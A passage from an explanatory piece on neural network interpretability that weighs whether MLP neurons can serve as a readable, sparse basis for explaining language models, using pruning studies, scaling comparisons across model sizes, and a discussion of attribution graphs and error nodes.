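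A fact can depend on many neurons even when each one is readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Discarding neurons with small individual effects could therefore remove most of what supports a fact. But a researcher could inspect the discarded neurons and recognize what they had in common, which isn't possible with an error node.

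Two other studies measured how many neurons a model needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. The experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and left intact an additional expert that is always active (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

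inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more neurons. A larger model can do without a larger share of its neurons on each token, yet the explanation that remains gets longer. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, and the experiments on DeepSeek-R1's experts showed that such averages can hide much greater damage to reasoning.

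Researchers still disagree about whether neurons give shorter explanations than learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, even after they set weak neuron activations to zero. These results don't necessarily conflict, because transcoders and sparse autoencoders are different tools.

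In an attribution graph, switching to neurons would replace the MLP error nodes with many weakly active neurons. A researcher could still prune those neurons, but would know exactly what each one had added to the residual stream, and could restore them in groups to test whether they mattered. The switch would not explain why attention heads attend where they do. It also would not remove interference weights, because neurons in different layers would still affect each other through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.
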